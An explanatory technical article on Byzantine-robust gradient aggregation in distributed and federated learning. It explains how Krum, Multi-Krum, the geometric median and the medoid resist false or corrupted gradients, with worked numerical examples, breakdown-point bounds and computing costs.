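# Krum and geometric-median gradient aggregation: how the rules work and why they weaken in high dimension

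## Why training across many machines needs more than an average

Krum and the geometric median are rules for combining the work of many computers that train one machine-learning model together. Each computer calculates a proposed change to the model, a long list of numbers, and sends it to a central machine. The central machine usually averages the proposals, which works well if they are all sound, but a single bad one can ruin the average. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proposed replacing the average with Krum, which picks one proposal that lies close to most of the others. The geometric median, a much older idea from statistics, instead finds a central point among the proposals. Both rules offer protection that averaging lacks, but they allow an error that grows with the number of adjustable numbers in the model, which is very large in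 modern models.

### Gradients and one round of training

A model of this kind is a function with a list x of d adjustable numbers, called its parameters. A cost function Q(x) measures how badly the model performs on the training data with those parameters. The gradient of Q at x, written ∇Q(x), is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the cost would rise if the corresponding parameter alone went up slightly. As an arrow in d-dimensional space, the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, computes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. If the cost is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), suitably small steps lead to the bottom. The cost of a neural network is far from convex, and El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault note in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018)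 that descent in this case ends in a flat region or a local minimum.

Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over the whole dataset at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its mean over all possible samples equals the true gradient, but any one estimate is noisy. The standard deviation of this noise falls only with the square root of the batch size, so a mini-batch of 100 examples has a tenth of the noise of a single example.

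To speed up training, each of n machines, called workers, gets a copy of the model and computes a gradient estimate from its own sample. Another machine, the parameter server, holds the official parameters.

1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker.
2. Each worker i draws a sample and computes its gradient estimate Vᵢ.
3. Each worker sends Vᵢ to the server. If nothing arrives from some worker, the server puts a vector of zeros in its place.
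4. The server combines the n vectors into one and updates the parameters:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here γₜ is the step size and F is the aggregation rule, which combines the n received gradients into one. In ordinary averaging, F adds the gradients and divides by n. Krum and alternative rules change only F.

Many data centres now combine gradients with all-reduce instead of a parameter server. *NEURON-Fabric* (2026) describes all-reduce as the common primitive for this step. Every machine contributes its gradient, the system sums or averages them, and every machine receives the result. No machine needs to hold all the individual gradients at once, so a rule that compares them requires extra communication. Most of the theory still assumes a parameter server, and assumes that it is reliable.

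### Workers that may send anything

A Byzantine worker may send any vector in the third step. The remaining workers are honest, meaning that they send independent estimates of the gradient. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, contrast Byzantine faults with the milder crash fault, where a machine works properly until it stops and then sends nothing more.

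The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals of a Byzantine army surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors. Lamport later recalled that he framed the problem as a story because he thought Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem had received more attention than it deserved. He first made the generals Albanian, but changed this after a colleague pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

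In the Byzantine generals problem, the generals can reach agreement only if more than two thirds of them are loyal. A trusted server makes training easier because the workers don't need to agree among themselves, but a majority of them must still be honest. If half the workers send mutually consistent gradients that serve some other purpose, the server can't tell from the vectors it receives which half is honest.

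The usual analysis assumes that the Byzantine workers act together and know everything. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, this includes the aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest workers have just computed. El Mhamdi and colleagues call this adversary omniscient but not omnipotent, because it acts only through the gradients of the workers it controls and cannot alter the server's state, impersonate an honest worker or delay a message. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is useful because a guarantee proved against this adversary also covers every weaker one, including ordinary bugs. The drawback is that a rule may lose some accuracy by defending against attacks that nobody could mount.

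The classical way to check workers' calculations in distributed computing is replication, in which several machines perform the same computation and compare results. Blanchard and colleagues reject it because every worker would have to process the same data, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work. If the workers vote on an update without recomputing it, they cannot tell whether it came from real data.

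### Where false gradients come from

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the conference version of the Krum paper, list software bugs, network asynchrony, biased local datasets and deliberate attackers as causes of failure. Faulty hardware is another cause. In *silent data corruption*, a chip returns a wrong result without raising an alarm, and the error can pass through the gradients into the parameters, according to Xia, Xu and colleagues in *TrainSDC* (2026). They cite an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect training every one to two weeks. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SDCs in the Wild* that Meta saw a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and attributed roughly 1.4 per cent of the failures to silent corruption by GPUs, or about one every eight days.

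The resulting errors can be very large. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. When the correct result of a multiplication was −8.58 × 10²⁰, one of those GPUs sometimes returned a value near zero, sometimes a large positive number, and sometimes infinity. A single flipped bit is enough to cause a very large error. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, flipping the highest exponent bit from zero to one multiplies a number by 2¹²⁸, which turns a gradient coordinate of 0.001 into about 3 × 10³⁵.

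Defective chips do not coordinate their errors, however, so the full Byzantine model overstates this danger. ByteDance's engineers replay suspicious computations to find the defective GPU, then remove it. Finding it is difficult because the standard stress tests miss more than 60 per cent of defective devices, according to Zheng and colleagues.

Malicious workers are a more natural worry in *federated learning*, where the workers are the phones and personal computers of the people whose data train the model. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) observes that these machines are less predictable than those in a data centre and may be open to coordinated attack. Researchers disagree about how many of them an attacker could really control. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that breaking into devices on a large scale is too expensive, so an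 attacker would realistically control only a small percentage. In its example, a server draws 10 of 100 workers at random in each round. If an attack needs at least four malicious workers in a round, the attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent probability of getting that many.

Attacking a training run is easier when anyone can join, because the attacker doesn't need to break into anybody's device. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a language model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, using participants who need not trust one another and who exchange heavily compressed updates instead of ordinary gradients.

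A worker can also follow the protocol faithfully and still send a harmful gradient if someone has tampered with its data. Critics of the Byzantine model had objected that machines in trusted hands do not send arbitrary vectors. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) replied with a theorem in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. In their setting, each user trains a personal model, and a penalty term ties it to a shared global one. An attacker can bring the global model to a given target with a converging sequence of false gradients if and only if the attacker can bring it as close as desired to that target by choosing a suitable false dataset. The proof uses a third kind of attack, in which the attacker reports a fixed false personal model. Honest training will produce that same model if it is given enough data labelled in accordance with it.

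The theorem requires convex losses, a constant step size, and a guarantee that any user who supplies enough data recovers the model those data reflect. Neural networks violate the convexity condition, so for them the equivalence is a reasonable but unproven guess. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) nonetheless interpret this result and later work as suggesting that the connection extends to training on a single machine and, less directly, to large language models. El Mhamdi and colleagues had argued similarly, on simpler grounds, that even on one machine SGD aggregates information from data, some of which may be corrupt.

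### One false gradient controls the average

Averaging has no defence against any of this. Blanchard and colleagues prove it for every rule that forms a fixed weighted sum,

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ,

where none of the weights is zero. The average is the case in which every weight equals 1/n. Let U be any vector the attacker likes, and let worker n be the only Byzantine one. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

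Multiplying the attacker's vector Vₙ by λₙ and adding the honest terms λ₁V₁ + … + λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁ cancels those terms and leaves F = U. The server could prevent this by setting λₙ to zero, but only if it knew which worker to exclude.

Suppose four workers train a model with two parameters. Three honest workers send the gradients (1, 2), (1.2, 1.8) and (0.8, 2.2), which add up to (3, 6) and average to (1, 2). An attacker who controls the fourth worker can reverse the server's step by making the average of all four gradients (−1, −2). The four must then add up to (−4, −8), so the attacker sends (−7, −14).

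Yang and colleagues give the same construction but add that it is crude, because with many workers the false vector has to be very long and a server would probably detect it. The server could then keep using the average and discard any suspiciously long vector. Whether that would work depends on how long the honest gradients are, and therefore on how noisy they are.

### Distance, spread and a running example

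In one experiment, El Mhamdi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, using 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers. The total number of workers, n, was 39, and the number of model parameters, d, was 1,000,000. The number of Byzantine workers that the rule must tolerate, f, was 9. Someone has to choose f in advance, in practice as a rough upper bound, because the server knows neither which workers are faulty nor how many. Nine in 39 is 23 per cent, which is a high share by the standards of critics of federated-learning research.

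If the true gradient is g, a lone attacker among 38 honest workers must send about −77g to make the average −g. Nine attackers working together against 30 honest workers must send a total of about −69g, or about −7.7g each, so each false vector is only about a tenth as long as the lone attacker's.

To compare that with the noise one needs a measure of distance. The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors u and v is the sum of the squared differences of their coordinates:

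‖u − v‖² = (u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (u_d − v_d)².

For d = 2 this is Pythagoras' theorem. Taking the square root gives the distance. The length of a vector, ‖u‖, is its distance from zero. Small differences add up when there are many coordinates. Two vectors that differ by 0.01 in each of a million coordinates have a squared distance of 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, so they are 10 apart. This is the same distance as between two vectors that differ by 10 in one coordinate and agree in all the others.

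Now let σ be the standard deviation of honest gradients in one coordinate. The expected squared distance of an honest gradient from g is then dσ², and its square root, σ√d, is the total spread: the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one. Two honest gradients lie farther from each other than either does from g, typically σ√(2d) apart, since both are noisy. (El Mhamdi and colleagues write σ for the whole of σ√d, so the factor √d is hidden in some of their formulas.)

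Suppose that σ = 0.01 and that g has length 1. With a million parameters, the total spread is 10, so an honest gradient has a typical length of √(1 + 100), a little over 10, and nearly all of it is noise. The nine colluding workers send shorter vectors, of length 7.7. A server that discarded the longest vectors would therefore discard honest gradients first, and the average would still point the wrong way in expectation. The server can also measure the distances between gradients, and Krum starts from those distances.

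## How Krum chooses a gradient

In the simplest rule based on these distances, the server adds up the squared distances from each received gradient to the other n − 1 and returns the gradient with the smallest sum. Blanchard and colleagues considered this rule before Krum and rejected it because two colluding Byzantine workers can make it return any gradient they choose.

### Why closeness to everyone fails

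Write V̄ for the average of the n received gradients, which is also their centre of mass. For any vector U,

‖U − V₁‖² + … + ‖U − Vₙ‖² = n‖U − V̄‖² + (‖V₁ − V̄‖² + … + ‖Vₙ − V̄‖²).

The bracketed term on the right is the same for every U, so the gradient nearest the average has the smallest sum. The rule therefore depends on the average, which an attacker can move at will.

A single attacker gains little from this. To move the average far, it has to send a remote vector. But the average moves only 1/n of the distance towards that vector, so the honest gradients end up much nearer to the average than the attacker's vector is. The attacker's vector can be chosen only if its distance from the honest mean is at most n/(n − 2) times that of the closest honest gradient. With seven workers, that factor is 1.4.

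Two attackers can collude by having one send a remote vector that moves the average and the other send the exact point where the average will land. Suppose that five honest workers send A (1.0, 1.0), B (1.2, 0.9), C (0.9, 1.2), D (1.1, 1.2) and E (0.8, 0.9), which add up to (5.0, 5.2). Attackers F and G want the server to use (−1, −1), so G sends exactly that. For the average to be (−1, −1) as well, the seven gradients must add up to (−7, −7), so F sends (−11, −11.2). G's gradient now equals the average, so no other gradient can have a smaller sum of squared distances, and the server returns it. F's vector is conspicuous, but that doesn't hurt the attack, because the server only has to choose G's. If there are more than two colluders, all but one of them can share the job of moving the average.

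Blanchard and colleagues also describe a more robust alternative. The server could examine every group of n − f gradients and choose the one with the smallest diameter, which is the distance between the two members farthest apart. Any group containing a remote vector would have a large diameter. But with 39 workers, 9 of them Byzantine, the server would have to examine about 212 million groups in every round.

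### The Krum rule

Krum is also based on the idea that n − f of the gradients should lie close together, but applies it to each gradient separately. It measures only how close a gradient is to its nearest neighbours.

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of received gradients.
2. For each gradient Vᵢ, it finds the n − f − 2 other gradients nearest to Vᵢ.
3. It adds up the squared distances from Vᵢ to those neighbours. The sum is the Krum score s(i).
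4. It returns the gradient with the lowest score. If several share the lowest score, it takes the one whose worker has the smallest identification number.

In symbols, with i → j meaning that Vⱼ is one of the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours of Vᵢ,

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over all j with i → j.

Krum outputs one of the received gradients, unaltered. In the running example of 39 workers, it scores each gradient using the 28 nearest neighbours and leaves out the 10 most distant gradients.

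Blanchard and colleagues named the rule after Krum, a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire around the start of the ninth century.

Krum requires n ≥ 2f + 3, which allows f to be as high as 18 with 39 workers. Every score then covers at least f + 1 neighbours. At most f − 1 of a Byzantine gradient's neighbours can also be Byzantine, so at least two must be honest. If the gradient lies far from the honest ones, those two distances alone give it a high score. With n = 2f + 1, each score would cover only f − 1 neighbours, so f attackers could all send the same vector and each get a score of zero. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the requirement could be relaxed.

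### Seven gradients

In this example, the five honest gradients are the same as before, but F sends (−5, −5) and G sends (−5, −4.8). With f = 2, n = 7 just meets the requirement, and each score covers the three nearest neighbours.

| Gradient | Three smallest squared distances | Krum score | Sum over all six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.0, 1.0) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15 | 141.84 |
| B (1.2, 0.9) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.16 | 0.31 | 144.67 |
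| C (0.9, 1.2) | 0.04, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.19 | 144.43 |
| D (1.1, 1.2) | 0.04, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.19 | 149.23 |
| E (0.8, 0.9) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.16 | 0.31 | 135.07 |
| F (−5, −5) | 0.04, 68.45, 72.00 | 140.49 | 362.64 |
| G (−5, −4.8) | 0.04, 66.13, 69.64 | 135.81 | 350.76 |

Krum returns A. F and G are as close to each other as C and D are, but each one's score also counts two more neighbours, both honest gradients more than eight units away. The plain average of all seven is (−0.71, −0.66), which points almost directly away from the honest average of (1.00, 1.04). The rule that adds up all the distances picks E, but only because E is the honest gradient nearest the attackers.

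Krum also withstands the earlier attack, with F at (−11, −11.2) and G at (−1, −1). G's three nearest neighbours are all honest and give it a score of 23.3, while A still scores 0.15.

Krum can still choose a Byzantine gradient, however. If G sends (1.0, 1.05) and F stays far away, G gets a score of about 0.07 and A about 0.10, so the server uses the Byzantine gradient. This does no harm here because the gradient is almost equal to the honest average. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) therefore overstate the guarantee in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* when they write that Krum ensures an update from a worker that behaves correctly. The hardest part of the original resilience proof deals with the case in which Krum chooses a Byzantine gradient, and it shows only that such a gradient cannot be too far from the true one.

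### Why n − f − 2 neighbours

For any honest gradient, at least n − f − 1 others are honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that Krum leaves out one more for safety, counting only the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. This leaves f + 1 gradients off the list, and since at most f of them can be Byzantine, at least one is honest. Every neighbour on the list, even a Byzantine one, is at least as close as that honest gradient. Attackers therefore cannot raise an honest gradient's score with distances larger than those between honest gradients, and the resilience proof relies on this.

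The list could be one entry longer. With n − f − 1 entries, it would leave out f gradients. If one entry were Byzantine, at most f − 1 of the gradients left out could be Byzantine, so an honest gradient would still lie at least as far away as the Byzantine entry.

Papers on Krum give different numbers of neighbours for the score, partly because some count a gradient as its own neighbour. This adds one to the number but doesn't change the score, since a gradient is at distance zero from itself. For this reason, Blanchard and colleagues sum the n − f − 1 smallest values when they calculate the running time, although their score has n − f − 2 neighbours.

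Some later papers change the rule slightly. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses the n − f nearest gradients including the gradient itself, which leaves n − f − 1 others, one more than in 2017. Its analysis covers every f below n/2. Bareilles and colleagues use the same n − f gradients and treat the rule as identical to the original, though the 2017 definition has one neighbour fewer. The difference rarely matters. In the seven-gradient example, a fourth neighbour raises A's score to 0.20, C's and D's to 0.37, and B's and E's to 0.49, and A still wins. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes the score as a mean squared distance instead of a sum, which doesn't affect the choice because every gradient has the same number of neighbours.

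The value of f matters more. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) studies a version of Krum that replaces f with the server's estimate of it. If the estimate is too low, attackers' gradients appear on honest gradients' neighbour lists. With f set to 0 in the seven-gradient example, each score covers five neighbours, every honest gradient has G on its list, and Krum chooses E again. If the estimate is too high, the lists become too short. With f set to 4, each gradient has one neighbour, and Krum could choose F or G if the two were identical. The requirement n ≥ 2f + 3 rules out this second mistake because it limits f to at most 2 when there are seven workers.

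### Computing cost

Computing one distance takes time proportional to d, and there are about n²/2 pairs. The server must also sort n lists of distances, each in time proportional to n log n. Blanchard and colleagues add these up to a running time of

O(n²(d + log n)),

which means that for large n and d the time grows no faster than this expression. In a model of any size log n is negligible beside d, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Brief Announcement*, give the cost simply as O(n²·d).

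With 39 workers there are 741 pairs, so for a million parameters the server computes 741 million squared coordinate differences. Averaging needs about 39 million additions. When there are few workers, Krum needs a modest multiple of the computation that averaging needs, but the amount grows with the square of the number of workers.

More importantly, Krum's running time grows linearly with d. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast this with standard outlier-detection tools, which mostly rely on principal component analysis, a search for the directions in which the data vary most. These tools take time at least proportional to d², which is 10¹² for a million parameters. Methods from distributed computing for reaching approximate agreement on vectors are slower still, at O(nᵈ).

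Flower, a framework for federated learning, computes all the distances with one matrix multiplication, which suits the hardware well. It uses the identity ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*). Flower applies the rule to the workers' updated parameters instead of their gradients, but keeps the original rule's n − f − 2 neighbours. An implementation must also handle coordinates that are infinite or not numbers, which a faulty chip or an attacker can easily produce and which would make ordinary comparisons of scores meaningless. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, that handles them.

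### The price when nobody attacks

Krum's larger drawback is that it uses only one worker's gradient in each step and discards the others. If every worker is honest, the average of n gradients has only 1/√n of the noise of a single one. In the running example, with all 39 workers honest, the average typically lies about 1.6 from the true gradient, compared with about 10 for a single gradient. Krum picks a central gradient instead of a random one, but this helps little if the noise in the million coordinates is independent, because all the honest gradients then lie almost equally far from the true one.

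According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Krum in the worst case converges at 1/n the speed of averaging, measured in steps, where n is the number of workers. At that rate, 39 honest workers would train the model no faster than one.

For the conference version of their paper, Blanchard and colleagues added experiments that trained classifiers on two small datasets, Spambase (4,601 e-mails, some of them spam) and MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits). Each honest worker used mini-batches of only three examples. With no Byzantine workers, Krum fell far behind averaging. One reviewer voted against the paper, arguing that anyone training a model would accept Krum only if certain that at least a third of the workers would be Byzantine, the proportion at which it showed an advantage.

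The reviewer was right about the lag, but the threshold of one third does not follow from it. A single faulty worker can ruin the average if its vector is bad enough. The tiny mini-batches also make Krum look worse than it would with larger ones. A single worker would need a batch of 117 to match the noise of an average over 39 workers with three examples each. Larger batches reduce the noise under both rules, and once the noise is small compared with the true gradient, the choice of rule affects training speed much less.

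Blanchard and colleagues tested this by increasing the batch size and recording the error after 500 rounds. Another reviewer objected that 500 batches of 100 examples total 50,000, less than one pass through MNIST, so the test covered only an early phase of training. That count is correct for Krum, which uses one batch per round, but averaging would have used many times more examples over the same rounds.

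### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum recovers much of the lost speed by averaging m gradients instead of returning one. The name covers two different procedures.

Blanchard and colleagues' 2017 preprint defines it by repeated selection. The server runs Krum, removes the winner, and repeats this on the remaining gradients until it has m winners to average. They require n − m > 2f + 2, so that enough gradients remain for Krum to work. The seven-gradient example breaks this condition. After A wins, six gradients remain and each score covers two neighbours. C and D tie for the lowest score, and C wins because it comes earlier in order. Five gradients then remain, and each score covers only one neighbour. F and G, which are 0.2 apart, now tie for the lowest score, and F is the third winner.

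Later work mostly uses a simpler definition, which computes the scores once and averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. The preprint mentions this alternative but leaves its resilience as an open question. In the seven-gradient example, m = 3 selects A, C and D, whose average is (1.00, 1.13), and m = 5 gives exactly the honest average. Damaskinos and colleagues, and Bareilles and colleagues, define Multi-Krum this way. *Linear Scalarization for Byzantine-robust learning on non-IID data* (2022) uses the same definition but calls it m-Krum, the preprint's name for repeated selection. From here on, "Multi-Krum" refers to this simpler definition.

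Scoring the gradients once is simpler and faster than repeated selection, which multiplies the running time by m if the server starts over each time. Scoring once also allows a larger m. In the running example, repeated selection can average at most 18 gradients, while a single round of scoring can average up to 28 under Damaskinos and colleagues' limit of n − f − 2, or 30 under Bareilles and colleagues' limit of n − f.

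If all the workers are honest, an average of 28 gradients lies about 1.9 from the true gradient, close to the 1.6 of the full average. *Supplementary proofs*, the appendix to *AGGREGATHOR*, puts Multi-Krum's speed at √(m/n) of averaging's, or 85 per cent for m = 28, whereas El-Mhamdi and colleagues put it at roughly m/n, or 72 per cent. The estimates differ probably because the first follows the standard deviation of an average, which falls with √m, and the second follows the variance, which falls with m. Computing the scores also takes time, and Damaskinos and colleagues measured an overhead of 19 per cent for Multi-Krum compared with ordinary TensorFlow when nobody attacked.

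Practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum, and Bareilles and colleagues cite several comparisons in which it beat Krum on both speed and robustness, including the one in the original conference paper. That experiment set m to n − f, the number of honest workers. A reviewer asked how the server could know this number, but the server already needs f to compute Krum's scores.

A large m does give attackers another way to influence the average, because their gradients need only be among the m lowest-scoring. If all nine Byzantine workers in the running example send vectors close enough to the honest ones, the average of the 30 lowest-scoring gradients includes nine Byzantine gradients and 21 honest ones.

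## The geometric median, the medoid and the coordinate-wise median

Krum leaves remote gradients off the neighbour lists, whereas median-type rules keep every gradient in the calculation but limit each one's influence. For example, the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 3, and it stays 3 if the 100 becomes a million. Vectors have no natural order, so statisticians have extended the median to them in several ways, which can give different answers.

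### Three definitions and some confusing names

The median of a set of numbers is also the point with the smallest total distance to them. The geometric median carries this property over to vectors. It is the point z, anywhere in d-dimensional space, that minimises

‖z − V₁‖ + ‖z − V₂‖ + … + ‖z − Vₙ‖.

The geometric median is unique whenever the inputs do not all lie on one line. Planners call it the Fermat–Weber point, the depot site that minimizes the total distance to n customers.

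The medoid minimises the same sum of distances as the geometric median, but it must be one of the n inputs. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the n first coordinates, then of the n second coordinates, and so on, without using the distances between vectors.

The name "GeoMed" can mean either the geometric median or the medoid. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) uses it for the geometric median and calls the coordinate-wise median the marginal median. El Mhamdi and colleagues use it for the medoid, so their results on "GeoMed" concern a rule that returns one of the received gradients. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) introduced the name RFA for an approximate geometric median. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) still uses the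 name, listing RFA, Krum and the coordinate-wise median among the usual rules.

The medoid is also easy to confuse with the rule that Blanchard and colleagues rejected before Krum. That rule picks the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, whereas the medoid has the smallest sum of plain distances. The difference is large. As Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, the average is the point that minimizes the sum of squared distances, so the squared rule favors vectors near the average. In the earlier attack, the squared rule returned G, but the medoid is A, whose distances add up to 20.84, against 28.59 for G.

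### Why a distant gradient pulls no harder than a near one

At the geometric median, no small move of z can reduce the total distance. When z moves, the distance ‖z − Vᵢ‖ changes fastest along the line through z and Vᵢ, and along that line it changes by exactly one unit per unit of movement, however long the distance is. Its gradient with respect to z is therefore a vector of length 1. Setting the sum of these gradients to zero gives the balance condition

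(V₁ − z)/‖V₁ − z‖ + … + (Vₙ − z)/‖Vₙ − z‖ = 0.

*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes the geometric median as a tug-of-war in which every participant pulls the point z towards its own vector with the same unit force. With squared distances, each pull would be proportional to the distance, so a remote vector would have the strongest pull.

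If z coincides with one of the inputs, that input can balance a pull of up to 1 in any direction, so z is the geometric median when the other inputs' pulls add up to a vector no longer than 1. In the Krum example, the pulls of the other four honest gradients at A (1.0, 1.0) add up to (0, 0.89), so A is the geometric median of the five. Adding F (−5, −5) and G (−5, −4.8) raises the length of the total pull at A to 1.51, which is more than A can balance, and the geometric median moves to about (0.94, 0.98), a shift of less than 0.07. Moving F a thousand times farther from that point along the same line would not change the result, because the direction of its pull would stay the same.

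A worker can still bring the geometric median closer to its preferred vector by reporting a false one. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that there is no fixed limit on the factor by which this can reduce the distance between them. The largest reductions require the other inputs to lie almost on a line and the preferred vector to be in a very particular place.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest fraction of inputs an attacker must corrupt to push the output arbitrarily far. The average of n inputs has a breakdown point of 1/n, since corrupting one input is enough. The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, which follows from the balance condition.

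Suppose that all n − f honest gradients lie within a distance r of some centre c, and that z lies farther out, at a distance R from c. Seen from z, the honest gradients all lie in roughly the same direction. Each pulls z towards c with a force of at least √(1 − r²/R²), while the f Byzantine gradients can pull the other way with a total force of at most f. The forces can balance only if

(n − f) · √(1 − r²/R²) ≤ f, or equivalently R ≤ r · (n − f)/√(n(n − 2f)).

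In the running example of 39 workers, 9 of them Byzantine, the factor multiplying r is 1.05, so the geometric median stays within 1.05r of c whatever the nine attackers send. The factor grows without limit as f approaches n/2. If f equals n/2 and the attackers all send the same vector U, then U is a geometric median, because the honest gradients pull on U with a total force of at most f, which the f inputs at U can balance.

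Chen and colleagues prove a similar bound with the factor 2(n − f)/(n − 2f), or 2.86 in the running example. Their bound is looser, but they extend it to approximate solutions.

These bounds don't guarantee that the output points in a useful direction. In the running example, the total spread r of the honest gradients is about 10, while the true gradient has length 1, so an output within 10.5 of the true gradient could still point in the opposite direction.

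The medoid's breakdown point is also one half. By the triangle inequality, a Byzantine gradient at a distance R from c can be the medoid only if R ≤ r(3n − 2f − 2)/(n − 2f), which is 4.6r in the running example. Xie and colleagues state that the medoid is not Byzantine-resilient, but the proof they cite, by Blanchard and colleagues, is about the rule that minimizes the sum of squared distances.

Xie and colleagues also report an experiment in which the medoid failed. Six of 20 workers sent the sum of the honest gradients, reversed and multiplied by 10²⁰. In exact arithmetic the medoid would still be an honest gradient, because an honest gradient has only six enormous distances in its sum and a Byzantine one has 14. The failure was likely due to numerical overflow, because the square of 10²⁰ is too large for the 32-bit numbers common in training. Once a few distances become infinite, every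 sum is infinite, and comparing the sums cannot identify the medoid. Krum withstood the same attack, and its scores for honest gradients would have included none of those distances.

The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median also ended at bad solutions in that test. Overflow may have contributed too, but both rules are vulnerable to such an attack. Six workers on the same side shift either median towards themselves, and if the honest gradients are noisy enough, the shift can outweigh the true gradient.

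### Computing the geometric median

No formula gives the geometric median directly. The usual method, which Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937, comes from rearranging the balance condition so that z stands alone on one side:

z = (w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ), where wᵢ = 1/‖Vᵢ − z‖.

The geometric median is thus a weighted average in which distant gradients have small weights. Since the weights depend on z, the server has to compute the median iteratively.

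1. It picks a starting point z, for example the plain average.
2. It computes the distance from z to every gradient.
3. It gives each gradient the weight wᵢ = 1/max(ν, ‖Vᵢ − z‖), where ν is a very small number.
4. It replaces z with the weighted average of the gradients.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The number ν prevents division by zero. In Weiszfeld's original method, z may land on one of the inputs, where the weight is undefined and the procedure stops even if that input is not the median. Programmers had long used the maximum in step 3 as a practical fix. Pillutla and colleagues showed that the modified steps minimise a smoothed version of the total distance, in which a quadratic curve replaces the sharp point of each distance function at distances below ν. Every step reduces this smoothed total until z reaches the minimum, and the smoothing changes the average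 distance by at most ν/2. They set ν to 10⁻⁶.

For the seven gradients, starting from the average, the steps are as follows.

| Step | z | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (−0.71, −0.66) | 24.14 |
| 1 | (0.17, 0.22) | 20.44 |
| 2 | (0.63, 0.67) | 18.54 |
| 3 | (0.82, 0.87) | 17.81 |
| 4 | (0.84, 0.91) | 17.75 |
| Limit | (0.94, 0.98) | 17.71 |

Three steps bring the sum within 0.6 per cent of its minimum. Progress then slows because z is within 0.04 of E, which now has a weight of about 28, more than twice the combined weight of the other six gradients. This slowdown is unlikely with a million noisy coordinates, because every honest gradient then lies far from the centre.

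Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five steps gave a good solution in their experiments. They used three, and so does *FedSECA* (2024). But a fixed number of steps is risky if the attackers' vectors are extremely long. Suppose the honest gradients lie close together and all the Byzantine ones lie at one point, a large distance D away. The average starts out displaced by f/n of D, and each step multiplies the displacement by roughly f/(n − f). In the running example, three steps leave about 0.8 per cent of D, so if D is 1,000, the result is still off by 8. A single flipped bit in a faulty chip can make one of 39 workers return a coordinate of 3 × 10³⁵, and three steps then leave an error of about 10²⁹.

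The exact geometric median would be unaffected, so its breakdown point of one half does not automatically carry over to a three-step approximation. Chen and colleagues' bound for approximate solutions has an extra term proportional to the length of the longest input, so they discard vectors above a length threshold before computing the median. Starting the approximation from the coordinate-wise median instead of the average would also help.

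Each Weiszfeld step computes n distances and one weighted average, so the number of operations is proportional to nd. In the running example, three steps take about 234 million coordinate operations, compared with 741 million for Krum's distances. The medoid needs the same pairwise distances as Krum, so with 39 workers it takes about as many operations as nine or ten Weiszfeld steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the medoid as easier to compute than the geometric median, which is true in the sense that it gives an exact answer in a fixed number of operations.

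Weiszfeld's method also suits federated learning because it needs only weighted averages of the workers' vectors, which are often all that cryptographic protocols let the server see. Krum compares individual vectors, so it can't run under such a protocol without further machinery. In Pillutla and colleagues' system, the server broadcasts z, each worker computes its own weight, and the protocol returns the weighted average. Three steps require three times the communication of ordinary averaging. The system aggregates updated parameters instead of gradients, and it assumes that even corrupted workers compute their weights correctly. It therefore doesn't cover the full Byzantine model, in which a worker could report an enormous weight. A server that sees the gradients can avoid this problem by computing the weights itself.

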